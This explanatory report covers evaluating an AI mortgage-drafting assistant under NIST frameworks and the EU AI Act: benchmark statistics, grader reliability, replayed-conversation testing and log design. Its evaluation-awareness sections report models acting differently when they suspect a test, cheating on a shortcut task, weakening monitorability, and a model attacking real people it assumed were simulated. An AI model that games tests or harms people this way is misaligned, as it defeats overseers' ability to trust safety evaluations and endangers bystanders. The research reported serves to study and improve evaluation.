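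### What the Generative AI Profile added

The 2023 text predates most commercial use of language models. In July 2024 NIST published a companion document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1), which replaced a draft from that April. The Profile keeps the framework's numbered items and adds suggested actions to many of them, organised around twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One is confabulation, NIST's term for false content that a model presents with confidence, such as an invented income figure.

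The suggested actions are more specific than the items they belong to. *Measure 1*, a page on the compliance-control catalogue myctrl.tools, lists fourteen actions for Measure 1. One is to break evaluation metrics down by demographic group, and others concern tracing the origin of digital content. The site labels them all "requirements", although NIST offers them only as suggestions.

Under Measure 2.5, the Profile warns against judging a system's abilities from narrow or anecdotal tests, and recommends checking the sources a model cites. Under Measure 2.13, it recommends showing that each metric measures the concept it is meant to measure, and estimating its bias and variance. The loan officers' re-marking exercise would be a simple way to do this.

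The breakdown by group would be harder for the vendor. US mortgage lenders collect data on applicants' race, ethnicity and sex for federal reporting, but the bank holds that data, so the vendor would need the bank to share it or to run that part of the test.

### What to report about a benchmark

Neither the framework nor the Profile explains in detail how to run a test on a language model. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) took this up in 2026 with two documents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models.

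The first, AI 800-2, sets out practices for automated benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its three parts as setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Smith (2026), in the trade-press summary *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, explains that evaluators should first document what they want to measure and how they will use the result. They should then document what the benchmark measures and whether it addresses that objective directly or only by proxy. A public arithmetic test, for example, would be a weak proxy for reading bank statements.

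Evaluators should report the uncertainty around each score, as a confidence interval or standard error, and avoid claims that go beyond the test. The Princeton University comment on the draft adds that they should document the settings they used, such as the number of attempts per task, and consider publishing results for individual tasks as well as the average. The draft treats the release of transcripts, the full record of what a model did in the test, as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want NIST to make transcripts a precondition for judging safety. When they examined transcripts from τ-bench, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, which the final scores would not have revealed.

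AI 800-2 would help the vendor with only part of its work. Smith reports that automated benchmarks work best for structured tasks with verifiable answers, and less well for subjective tasks or those with a person in the loop. Benchmarks therefore suit checking whether income figures were copied correctly. The vendor would need other methods to assess whether a draft describes an applicant fairly and whether a loan officer catches its mistakes.

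NIST released AI 800-2 as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It still appears to be a draft. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, issued a guide to automated evaluations that links to the draft version. In early December, CAISI's news list on the NIST website showed no final version, though the list is incomplete.

The second document, AI 800-3, is a finished report on statistics. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. If the vendor's 94% describes only the 1,000 stored applications, it is benchmark accuracy. A bank needs generalised accuracy because it will use the assistant on next year's applicants. Estimates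 of it are less certain because they also depend on which applications happened to be in the test. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

AI 800-3 asks evaluators to state which of the two they are estimating, to adopt an explicit statistical model and to disclose its assumptions. It recommends considering a generalised linear mixed model, a method already common in other fields. In a simple version, if *p*ᵢ is the probability that a language model answers question *i* correctly, then

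log(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)) = *a* + *b*ᵢ,

where *a* reflects the model's general ability on the test and *b*ᵢ how easy question *i* is. The method treats the values of *b*ᵢ as random draws from a wider population of questions. It needs more assumptions than a plain average, but if they hold it gives a more precise estimate of generalised accuracy. NIST demonstrated it with 22 language models on three public benchmarks.

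The method also separates two kinds of failure that an average score does not distinguish. A set of models scored about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. The models answered repeated questions more consistently on the table problems than on the logic questions, but their performance varied more between questions.

This difference would matter to a bank. Suppose the vendor runs 1,000 applications through the assistant five times each and gets 94% of the drafts right. The same 60 applications might fail every time, perhaps because they contain handwritten documents, and the bank could send such applications straight to a loan officer. Or every application might have a 6% chance of failing on each run. About 27% of the applications would then fail at least once in five runs, and the bank could not predict which. Researchers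 at Princeton University make the same point about AI agents and ask NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. In their tests of 14 models from three leading developers, reliability had improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025.

A credit vendor will rarely find a public benchmark that suits its product. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes a draft four-stage method for building a custom assessment. The organisation starts from its own objectives, then designs test events and chooses tools that yield data on the concepts it cares about. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026. In July, NIST also began a programme that scores models on test data their developers have never seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Hidden data would address the vendor's worry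 that a model was trained on the test data. The programme starts with models that process both images and text, which might be used to read a photographed payslip, but it doesn't test finished credit tools.

### The draft of version 2.0

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the *Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (SI RMF 2.0). The new name follows the federal government's change of terminology that autumn. Comments are open until 8 February 2027, and version 1.0 remains the final text until NIST adopts a new one.

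gHale (2026) reports in *AI Risk Management Framework Updated*, on the industrial security site ISSSource, that NIST's draft keeps the framework's overall structure of four functions and 72 subcategories. The draft is compatible with version 1.0, so existing users should not need to change their practices much. NIST has added material on generative AI and agents, clarified the roles of organisations, matched the functions more closely to the stages of a system's life, and put more emphasis on the benefits of AI.

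Measure therefore remains a function, and a vendor should be able to keep most of its records. But the wording of individual items could have changed even though the total is still 72. A vendor that files its test reports under "Measure 2.5" would need to compare the two versions of that item before reusing the label under the new framework.

### How a voluntary framework gains legal weight

Legislators can make following NIST's advice part of a legal defence. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised risk management framework for AI. Those other frameworks would seem to include the AI RMF itself. Following the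 Profile alone does not protect a company, because it must also have discovered the violation. The statute accepts other routes to discovery, such as adversarial testing or a complaint.

A company that relies on the internal-review route can use its measurement records as evidence in its own favour. It would have to show that it substantially complied with the Profile, which is made up of suggestions, and the Texas Act does not define how many of them it must follow. A dated register under Measure 1.1 and a set of test reports would make a much better case than a policy that mentions NIST. Because the Act refers to the most recent version of the Profile, NIST can change what the defence requires without a vote by the Texas legislature.

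The defence matters less for lending than it might seem. The Act prohibits AI systems developed or deployed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove that intent. A federally insured bank that complies with banking law also counts as complying with this ban. The vendor has more reason to care about the defence because it is not a bank.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 went further, expressly covering lending decisions and requiring reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A company had a defence if it discovered and cured a violation and otherwise complied with the NIST framework or an equivalent. In 2025 the legislature postponed the start date from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time to revise the law. The 2024 text may therefore no longer reflect what Colorado requires, and a lender would have to check the current statute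 before relying on the defence.

Buyers can also lead vendors to follow NIST's methods. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement. A vendor that wants federal customers therefore has a commercial reason to produce the evidence that evaluators look for, whether or not the law requires it.

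A private contract can make the framework binding between two companies. But if the bank's contract says only that the vendor will "align with the NIST AI RMF", the bank gains little, since the framework lets users choose among its items. The bank would do better to name the records it wants, such as a test on its own mix of documents for every new model version, a list of unmeasured risks, and the results of a check on the vendor's marking. If the vendor failed to deliver one of these, the bank could show a breach without arguing about what "align" means.

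### Why there is no pass mark

An organisation can follow all of Measure and still release a bad system. The vendor could find that the assistant gets a quarter of self-employed applicants' drafts wrong, document this in full and still sell it. Measure 2.6 says that the remaining safety risk should not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, but the organisation sets that tolerance.

Princeton University researchers point to aviation as an alternative. An aircraft must meet specific reliability targets before it enters service, and the targets depend on how serious a failure would be. The researchers suggest that reliability thresholds could inform decisions about deploying AI in a similar way.

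NIST leaves the level of acceptable risk open because, according to the framework, it depends heavily on context and use, differs between organisations, and changes as policies and norms change. NIST says organisations should follow existing risk criteria in their sector or profession, and define a reasonable tolerance where there are none. It also concedes that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some contexts while the difficulties of setting tolerances remain unresolved.

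The same argument applies to the AI Act, but it is stronger for the NIST framework, which covers both film recommendations and medical diagnosis. The aviation comparison also depends on things that NIST lacks, including the power to keep a product off the market. The argument is weaker where NIST leaves the question to the sector, because US banking rules set no maximum error rate for drafted credit assessments. The vendor and the bank still have to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. The bank could at least set its own limit before it sees the vendor's results, such as no more than one wrong debt figure in 500 drafts, and write it into the contract.

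## Experiments on whether evaluation results can be relied on

A bank whose contract sets a limit on wrong debt figures still has to decide whether to rely on the vendor's test. An honestly reported result can still mislead the bank if the test measures the wrong thing, covers too few applications, or runs the model in conditions that differ from real work. Researchers have studied these problems in experiments, mostly on public benchmarks and large developers' safety tests. Hardly any of this work concerns credit tools, so some of it applies to the credit assistant only by analogy.

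### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of construct validity. It began with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six machine learning and language processing conferences. Keywords and a screening model cut these to 522. A team of 29 experts read those papers, kept the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

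| Weakness | Share of the 445 benchmarks | What it would look like in a test of the credit assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of what the benchmark measures | 21.8% | The vendor reports "quality" without saying what a good draft contains |
| No evidence that the test measures it | 46.6% | Nobody checks whether high-scoring drafts help loan officers |
| Only invented tasks | 28.5% | The vendor makes up all the payslips |
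| Items chosen purely because they were available | 12.3%, and another 27.0% in part | The vendor uses whatever old files it has |
| No human baseline | 67.6% | Nobody knows how often loan officers miscopy figures |
| No uncertainty estimate or statistical test | 84.0% | The vendor reports 94% and nothing else |

When papers did give a definition, the reviewers judged it contestable in 47.8% of cases. "Harmlessness" is a typical example, because two teams can test it, disagree about the result and both be right by their own definitions.

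Test items chosen for convenience can distort a score in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, because pupils sit it without calculators. A model's score on that exam does not predict how the model handles larger numbers. A vendor that invents payslips for a test could make the same mistake by giving everyone a salary of €3,000 and no overtime.

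About a fifth of the benchmarks (21.1%) required answers in a structured format. A model that reads a payslip correctly but misplaces a bracket then gets no credit, so the score mixes reading with formatting. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the score is used to show. If other bank software has to process the answer, a misplaced bracket is a failure, but the vendor should count it separately from reading errors.

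The percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers research published up to 2024, and a vendor's private test could be better or worse. A score may be right even when a definition is missing, but the buyer has little reason to think so.

Bean and colleagues offer a checklist as a remedy: define the ability, measure its components separately, sample the tasks systematically, and check any program that reads the answers. This costs little, but a vendor can complete a checklist and still have picked a poor measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes a statistical approach from psychology. Tests of the same ability should give correlated scores, and those correlations should be distinct from the ones with tests of other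 abilities. In the simplest model, the score on test *i* is

*x*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*f* + *e*ᵢ,

where *f* is the hidden ability, *λ*ᵢ is how strongly the test reflects it, and *e*ᵢ is error specific to the test.

The vendor could try this method on tests of whether its drafts are fair. Loan officers' ratings of tone and a count of unsupported negative remarks should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with copying accuracy. But the method needs scores from many models, and the vendor has one product. If it used 20 versions of its prompt instead, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.77, which is too wide to show whether the correlation is weak or strong. Two tests can also correlate because they share a defect.

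### How far chance can move a score

Suppose the assistant copies 450 of 500 income and debt figures correctly, a score of 90%. If each figure is an independent case, the standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1/500) = 0.0134, or about 1.3 percentage points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 87.4% to 92.6%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples.

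The figures are probably not independent. If they come from 100 applications with five figures each, one blurred photograph can cause errors in all five. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of figures per application and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same application. With *m* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.5, the variance triples, so the standard error rises to 2.3 points and the interval widens to 85.4% to 94.6%. If errors always occurred together, the vendor would in effect have tested only 100 cases.

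Miller worked out these methods for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library that implements them, cites his finding that correct standard errors can be more than three times the ones researchers usually report. If the standard error in the example were three times as large, the interval would run from 82.1% to 97.9%. The same correction applies when a vendor runs the same application repeatedly, because five runs of 100 applications should not be counted as 500 separate applications. *evalci* also warns that when a model's answers involve some randomness, its scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

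Article 15 requires the vendor to declare an accuracy level, but not a confidence interval. Suppose the vendor declares 90% from 500 independent figures, and the bank gets 86% on 200 of its own. The four-point gap could easily be chance, because the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points. That would make it hard for a supervisor to prove the declaration false and for the bank to rely on it. If the vendor published the interval and the number of separate applications behind it, both would see immediately that the gap could be chance.

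Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many applications. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 88% between two versions of the assistant, the vendor would need about 3,800 independent applications for each version. It would need fewer if it gave both versions the same applications and compared the results case by case. A larger sample does not correct for being unrepresentative.

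### Wording, leaked questions and automatic graders

A vendor also has to decide how to phrase the test. Researchers at OpenAI measured how much one choice of wording can matter by varying what AI agents were told about the purpose of the test (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). The agents met warnings, restrictions or other obstacles during long tasks and had to decide how to respond.

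According to the consultancy SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, the model GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when the test's stated purpose was to check whether it respected warnings, but 18% of the time when the stated purpose was to check whether it resisted prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in its material). A plausible explanation is that a model looking for planted instructions treats a genuine warning as one of them. Whatever the explanation, a tester who reported only the score would have left out the stated purpose, which affected the result.

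This is an extreme case, and smaller changes of phrasing should usually matter less. Bean and colleagues recommend including several phrasings of each question because language models are sensitive to minor variations. If five phrasings gave 94%, 93%, 91%, 94% and 88%, the vendor should report the average of 92% and the range, because the product reached 94% only with the most favorable phrasings. In a finished credit assistant, the vendor can hold the main instructions constant, but applicants' documents and what loan officers type will still vary, and no list of phrasings fully covers that variation.

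Leaked test questions raise scores without improving the product. If a share *c* of the questions was in the training data and the model answers all of those correctly, a true accuracy *a* becomes an observed score of

*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*.

A model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 85% if a quarter of the questions have leaked. Correcting the score is simple if the tester knows the leaked share, *c*, but usually only the model developer could find it out. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found signs that many leading models had memorised test data from two well-known mathematics benchmarks. It also notes that OpenAI acknowledged using data from both in training GPT-4. Reusing data from earlier benchmarks makes the problem worse, and 42.6% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues (2025) did this.

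Confidential loan files are less likely than public exam questions to have leaked into a model's training data. But the vendor can also inflate its score by repeatedly adjusting its prompt to do better on the same 1,000 applications. The remedy is to set aside fresh applications, ideally newer than the model's training data, and use them only once. This gets expensive, and the vendor's contract would need to bar the model developer from keeping and training on the applications it receives, because the test set would then no longer be secret.

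Human markers are slow, so many testers have a language model grade the answers. Of the 445 benchmarks, 17.1% used this method at least in part. Prandi and colleagues give an unusually full account of checking a grader. They needed one to sort benchmark questions into legal categories, and compared three models with human experts on 597 questions. The measure was Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

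where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. For the categories that describe what a model can do, the three models scored 0.67, 0.69 and 0.75. For those that describe how it tends to behave, they scored 0.74, 0.77 and 0.82. The choice of grader alone therefore made a noticeable difference.

Kappa is useful because plain agreement can be high even when a grader doesn't check the drafts. If 94% of the assistant's drafts are correct, a program that passes every draft agrees with the loan officers 94% of the time, but its kappa is zero.

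Rare errors need even more care because a grader's false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose the assistant invents an income figure in one draft in 1,000, and a grader catches every case but also wrongly flags 1% of sound drafts. In 100,000 drafts, it would flag 100 with invented figures and about 1,000 sound ones. The vendor can correct the total by re-marking a sample by hand, as under NIST's Measure 2.13. This works less well for errors that the grader and the tired loan officer both overlook, and a grader from the same model family as the assistant may well share some of its blind spots.

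### Benchmarks matched to legal duties

The AI Act names qualities such as accuracy and robustness without saying how to score them, so researchers have tried to connect them to existing benchmarks. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), an early attempt, translated the Act's principles into technical requirements, assigned benchmarks to them and tested 12 popular language models. It found serious shortcomings in both the models and the benchmarks. A survey, *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), counts about 27 benchmarks in the suite and reports that no model complied fully.

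The tested models are long out of date, and saying that a model "complied" overstates the result, because the designers of such a suite set any threshold in it. Also, most of the requirements apply to high-risk systems, whereas the researchers tested general models rather than finished products. They acknowledged that developers might show better compliance by giving regulators information they keep private. The study's lasting contribution is its translation of the legal requirements into technical ones, which a vendor could use as a starting point for choosing its own tests.

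Prandi and colleagues took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and asked which of the model characteristics listed in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice each question tested. The Code lists 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies, and a question could count towards several of these.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% unreliable performance. Five categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict with them. There were five questions on autonomy, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, and 31 on offensive hacking.

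Even the large question totals cover less than they seem to. Most of the hallucination questions came from a general knowledge exam. The grader counted any factual question as a test of hallucination because a wrong answer is a false statement. Such questions give little evidence of whether a model invents a salary when a payslip is illegible. Of the more than 56,000 questions on discriminatory bias, 96.4% came from a single benchmark, which covers nine protected characteristics from a largely Western viewpoint.

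The gaps are real for these six benchmarks, but they don't show that developers leave the risks untested. The researchers' survey of company documents lists SecureBio, a biology benchmark that OpenAI and Anthropic used but that is not among the six. Developers also run private tests. Only 17 of the nearly 195,000 questions concern weapons knowledge, so the 597 that experts checked probably included none. The high kappa is therefore almost no evidence of how well the grader recognises the rarest categories.

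For the credit vendor, the result is mainly a reason not to rely on someone else's score. A model's score on a public bias benchmark reflects its answers to short questions about stereotypes. The vendor could test its own tool by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or sex and comparing the drafts. This would reveal direct effects of those details but miss bias that works through things like postcode or gaps in employment.

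### When a model recognises a test

A language model that recognises or suspects it is being tested may act differently as a result, a problem called evaluation awareness. Most of the evidence comes from tests of whether models misbehave, because a difference in behaviour would do the most harm there.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, presents findings on whether people can still keep track of what AI agents do. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the team expected. One test result concerns evaluation awareness. In a test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in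 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

A model can consider that it might be being tested without acting on that thought. Anthropic tried to measure how often models do act on it, using tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judging model found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Readers therefore can't tell whether the safety results overstate or understate the model's safety, only that they need correcting.

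A model's output is also an uncertain guide to whether it recognises a test. The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised the test less often, or it may have recognised it just as often but mentioned it less. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

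Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence of how that awareness affects its behaviour. In the 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, and in 7% after peralice added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used one deliberately obvious trap, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

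This evidence suggests that a test makes a model look safer than it is, but Hsu and Arnesen found the reverse. They compared agents' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six models they studied did worse in the tests. Simply telling the agent that it was being evaluated produced no significant change. Its decisions depended on what it thought the test was for, and the gaps were largest in models that most often guessed the purpose wrong.

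The two sets of results may be compatible. The line peralice added described what the benchmark measured, so it may have worked as a hint about the purpose, and the models and tasks also differed. But the disagreement about direction is a problem for anyone using the results, because it rules out a simple correction such as doubling every failure rate from a test.

The error could be large. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs when it suspects a test and in 34% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs but only 10% of runs in actual use, the measured rate will be 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34% = 9.7%, while the rate in use will be 31.3%. More test runs would make the 9.7% estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

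In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people outside the task during one of AISI's security tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A developer who dismisses a failure because "the model knew it was a test" is therefore relying on a judgement that Mythos 5 got wrong. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such conduct as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

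This probably has little effect on how accurately a credit assistant copies a salary, since there is no obvious reason for it to read a payslip better or worse when the input looks like a test. Its tone and caution could change, however. For example, an application from "Jane Sample, 1 Test Street" might get a more guarded draft than a real one. The vendor can check this by comparing the drafts for real and invented applications of similar difficulty.

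### Replaying real conversations

The most direct remedy is to make the test as close to real use as possible. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI did this. The researchers took conversations between users and an earlier model and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They then used an automatic grader to measure how often the replies contained each kind of misconduct. After release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compared the two rates.

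The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Suspicion of being tested was about as high in the replayed conversations as in real ones, and far lower than in traditional evaluations. For kinds of misconduct whose frequency changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The improvement is clear but rests on few cases.

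Predicting the actual rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories than assuming the rate would stay the same as the previous model's, but it was no more accurate overall. Its largest error was for a behaviour the researchers call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the model's tools behaved, so better engineering might reduce them.

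A bank could similarly replay last year's mortgage applications through each new version of the assistant, if data protection law allows it. OpenAI's results may not carry over, because the study left out business customers, software connections and conversations with attached files, and the credit assistant involves all three. A vendor releasing its first product would have no earlier conversations to replay. The study also tested public chat data, which outsiders could use, and found that it gave weaker but still useful predictions.

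Training models to stop mentioning tests would be a poor substitute. Hobbhahn worries that it could hide models' awareness of being tested without making it less common. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with replayed conversations, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers search for bad behaviour. These methods have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than a higher score on any one.

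### How much a clean result can establish

A controlled test works best for comparing two versions of a product on the same applications. If the vendor replaces the language model and changes nothing else, any drop in accuracy too large to be explained by chance is due to the new model. A test can also prove that a failure is possible. One draft with an invented salary is enough, even if a second run does not reproduce the error, as long as the vendor keeps the documents and the output.

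Showing that a failure is rare takes much more testing. If a test of *n* independent drafts turns up no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After a thousand clean drafts, the rate could still be three errors per thousand, or 150 a year at a bank that handles 50,000 applications a year. To show that the assistant gets a debt figure wrong in fewer than one in 500 drafts, the vendor would need to test about 1,500 drafts if it found no such errors, or about 2,400 if it found one.

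Those figures apply to next year's applications only if these resemble the test applications and the assistant treats both alike. The figures also cover only the assistant's draft. A loan officer's chance of catching a wrong debt figure in it depends on the officer, the workload and how often the assistant has been right before, and the vendor can learn about that only by studying people at work with the tool.

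## Automatic event logs under Article 12

Once a bank starts using the credit assistant, the software can keep a running log of its inputs, its outputs and the loan officer's changes. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which applies to credit tools from 2 December 2027, lets the vendor decide nearly everything about what the log contains.

### What the system must be able to record

Article 12(1), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The vendor therefore has to build logging into the product, and screenshots that loan officers save by hand would not be enough.

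The Act does not define an event or specify the lifetime in years. Flux Point Studios, a software company, takes the lifetime to end when the system goes out of service, so moving to a new database or supplier would not interrupt the duty to log. The assistant must write entries throughout its lifetime, while Articles 19 and 26(6) set how long each entry must be kept.

Paragraph 2 gives the test for choosing events. The log must make the system's functioning traceable to a degree "appropriate to the intended purpose", and it must cover events relevant to three purposes:

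- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification;
- the provider's post-market monitoring under Article 72;
- the deployer's own monitoring under Article 26(5), which has the bank watch how the system operates, warn the vendor and the authority if it sees such a risk, and suspend use.

Recital 71, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reproduces, treats logs and technical documentation as parts of one body of information. Authorities need this information to trace how a system behaved and verify that it complies.

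The Act states the purposes of logging but doesn't specify data fields, so the vendor has to work out what to log from its own risk assessment. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests that the vendor define the intended use and any planned changes, list the situations that could create a risk or a substantial modification, decide how to recognise each one, and then choose what to log for it. The vendor's risk file might include a hurried loan officer who signs drafts without reading them. The vendor would then need to log when the officer opened the draft and when they signed it, because error messages and outputs alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

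The vendor can choose the technology. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act requires outcomes such as traceability but does not specify an architecture.

### A list that applies only to biometric identification

Paragraph 3 sets minimum contents for logs, but only for systems under point 1(a) of Annex III, which covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. These logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database against which the system checked the input, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The list suits these systems because a face search needs a database, and Article 14(5) generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

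Several guides apply the list more broadly than Article 12 does. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* presents nearly the same four items as the minimum for high-risk systems in general. Compliance Kit's *Logging Obligation (Article 12 EU AI Act)* attributes a similar set to paragraph 2, which contains no such list. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a design for an automated compliance checker, flags logs that lack "mandatory fields", including an operator's identity and risk flags. Article 12 does not require these fields for a credit tool, though they may be useful.

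Even a bank's system for comparing an applicant's selfie with a passport photo falls outside paragraph 3, because point 1(a) excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. A vendor that relied on the list in paragraph 3 could also produce a poor log for the credit assistant. It would look for a reference database that the assistant does not have, and it might leave out the model version and the draft itself, which are not on the list.

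### How long to keep the logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*). Article 26(6) requires deployers to do the same with the logs under their control.

Control of the logs depends largely on where the assistant runs. The vendor will hold most of them if it hosts the assistant, and the bank will if the assistant runs in the bank's data centre. *Right to History* (2026) objects that Article 12 assumes a central provider and fits badly where people run AI agents on their own computers. For a bank, the two duties fit together fairly well, but neither clearly covers a log that only the model developer holds, which the vendor would have to obtain by contract.

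Two further provisions make the logs usable as evidence. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to explain, where relevant, how the bank can collect, store and interpret the logs. Article 21 lets an authority, if it gives reasons, demand access to the logs the provider controls.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for mortgage lending. A borrower who cannot afford the loan may not miss a payment for years, and a rejected applicant may complain after the six months have passed. The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, which is a reason to keep at least some fields for longer. Financial institutions that are providers keep their logs with the records that financial services law requires, and that law may determine how long they keep them.

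### One record from the credit assistant

Suppose that an applicant's payslips show a net income of €2,850 a month. Repayments on an existing loan and the proposed mortgage would come to €1,310. The assistant writes €3,850 in its draft, and the officer notices. A record of the event might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Main purposes under Article 12(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Request at 10:42:07 on 14 March 2028, draft ready at 10:42:31 | All three, since it puts events in order |
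| Model and prompt versions | The developer's exact version name; the vendor's prompt 3.2 | Spotting a substantial modification; post-market monitoring |
| Settings | Temperature 0, maximum length 900 words | Spotting a substantial modification |
| Retrieved documents | Three payslips, one bank statement, lending policy version 12 | Spotting risks; post-market monitoring |
| Input | Extracted text, including "net income €2,850" | Spotting risks; post-market monitoring |
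| Output | The full draft, including "net income €3,850" | All three |
| Tool calls | Calculator: 1,310 ÷ 3,850 = 34% | Spotting risks |
| Reviewer's action | Officer 27 changed the income to €2,850, left the ratio at 34%, signed at 10:49:02 | All three |

The vendor can use these fields to locate the fault. The document reader extracted the right figure, so the error arose when the model used it. The model then passed the wrong income to the calculator, which divided correctly. The record also shows that the officer corrected the income but failed to update the ratio that depends on it, which should have been 46%. An output log alone would have shown the wrong income but not the correction.

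The vendor can use the version fields to compare the running system with the one in its technical documentation. Across many records, the input field can show drift, such as a growing share of photographed payslips, and the bank can track how often the reviewer makes corrections.

*Traccia* (2026), a design for an AI logging platform, uses many of the same elements. It attaches a model identifier, session information and the reviewer's decision to each record. It also adds a hash of the input and of the output. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data gives a different code.

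A single record works less well when several AI agents share the task. One agent might read the documents, another check them against the lending policy and a third write the draft. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that no single log then captures the whole decision, because the evidence is spread across several places. Using the same case number in every log would help the vendor assemble the evidence, provided each supplier kept its part.

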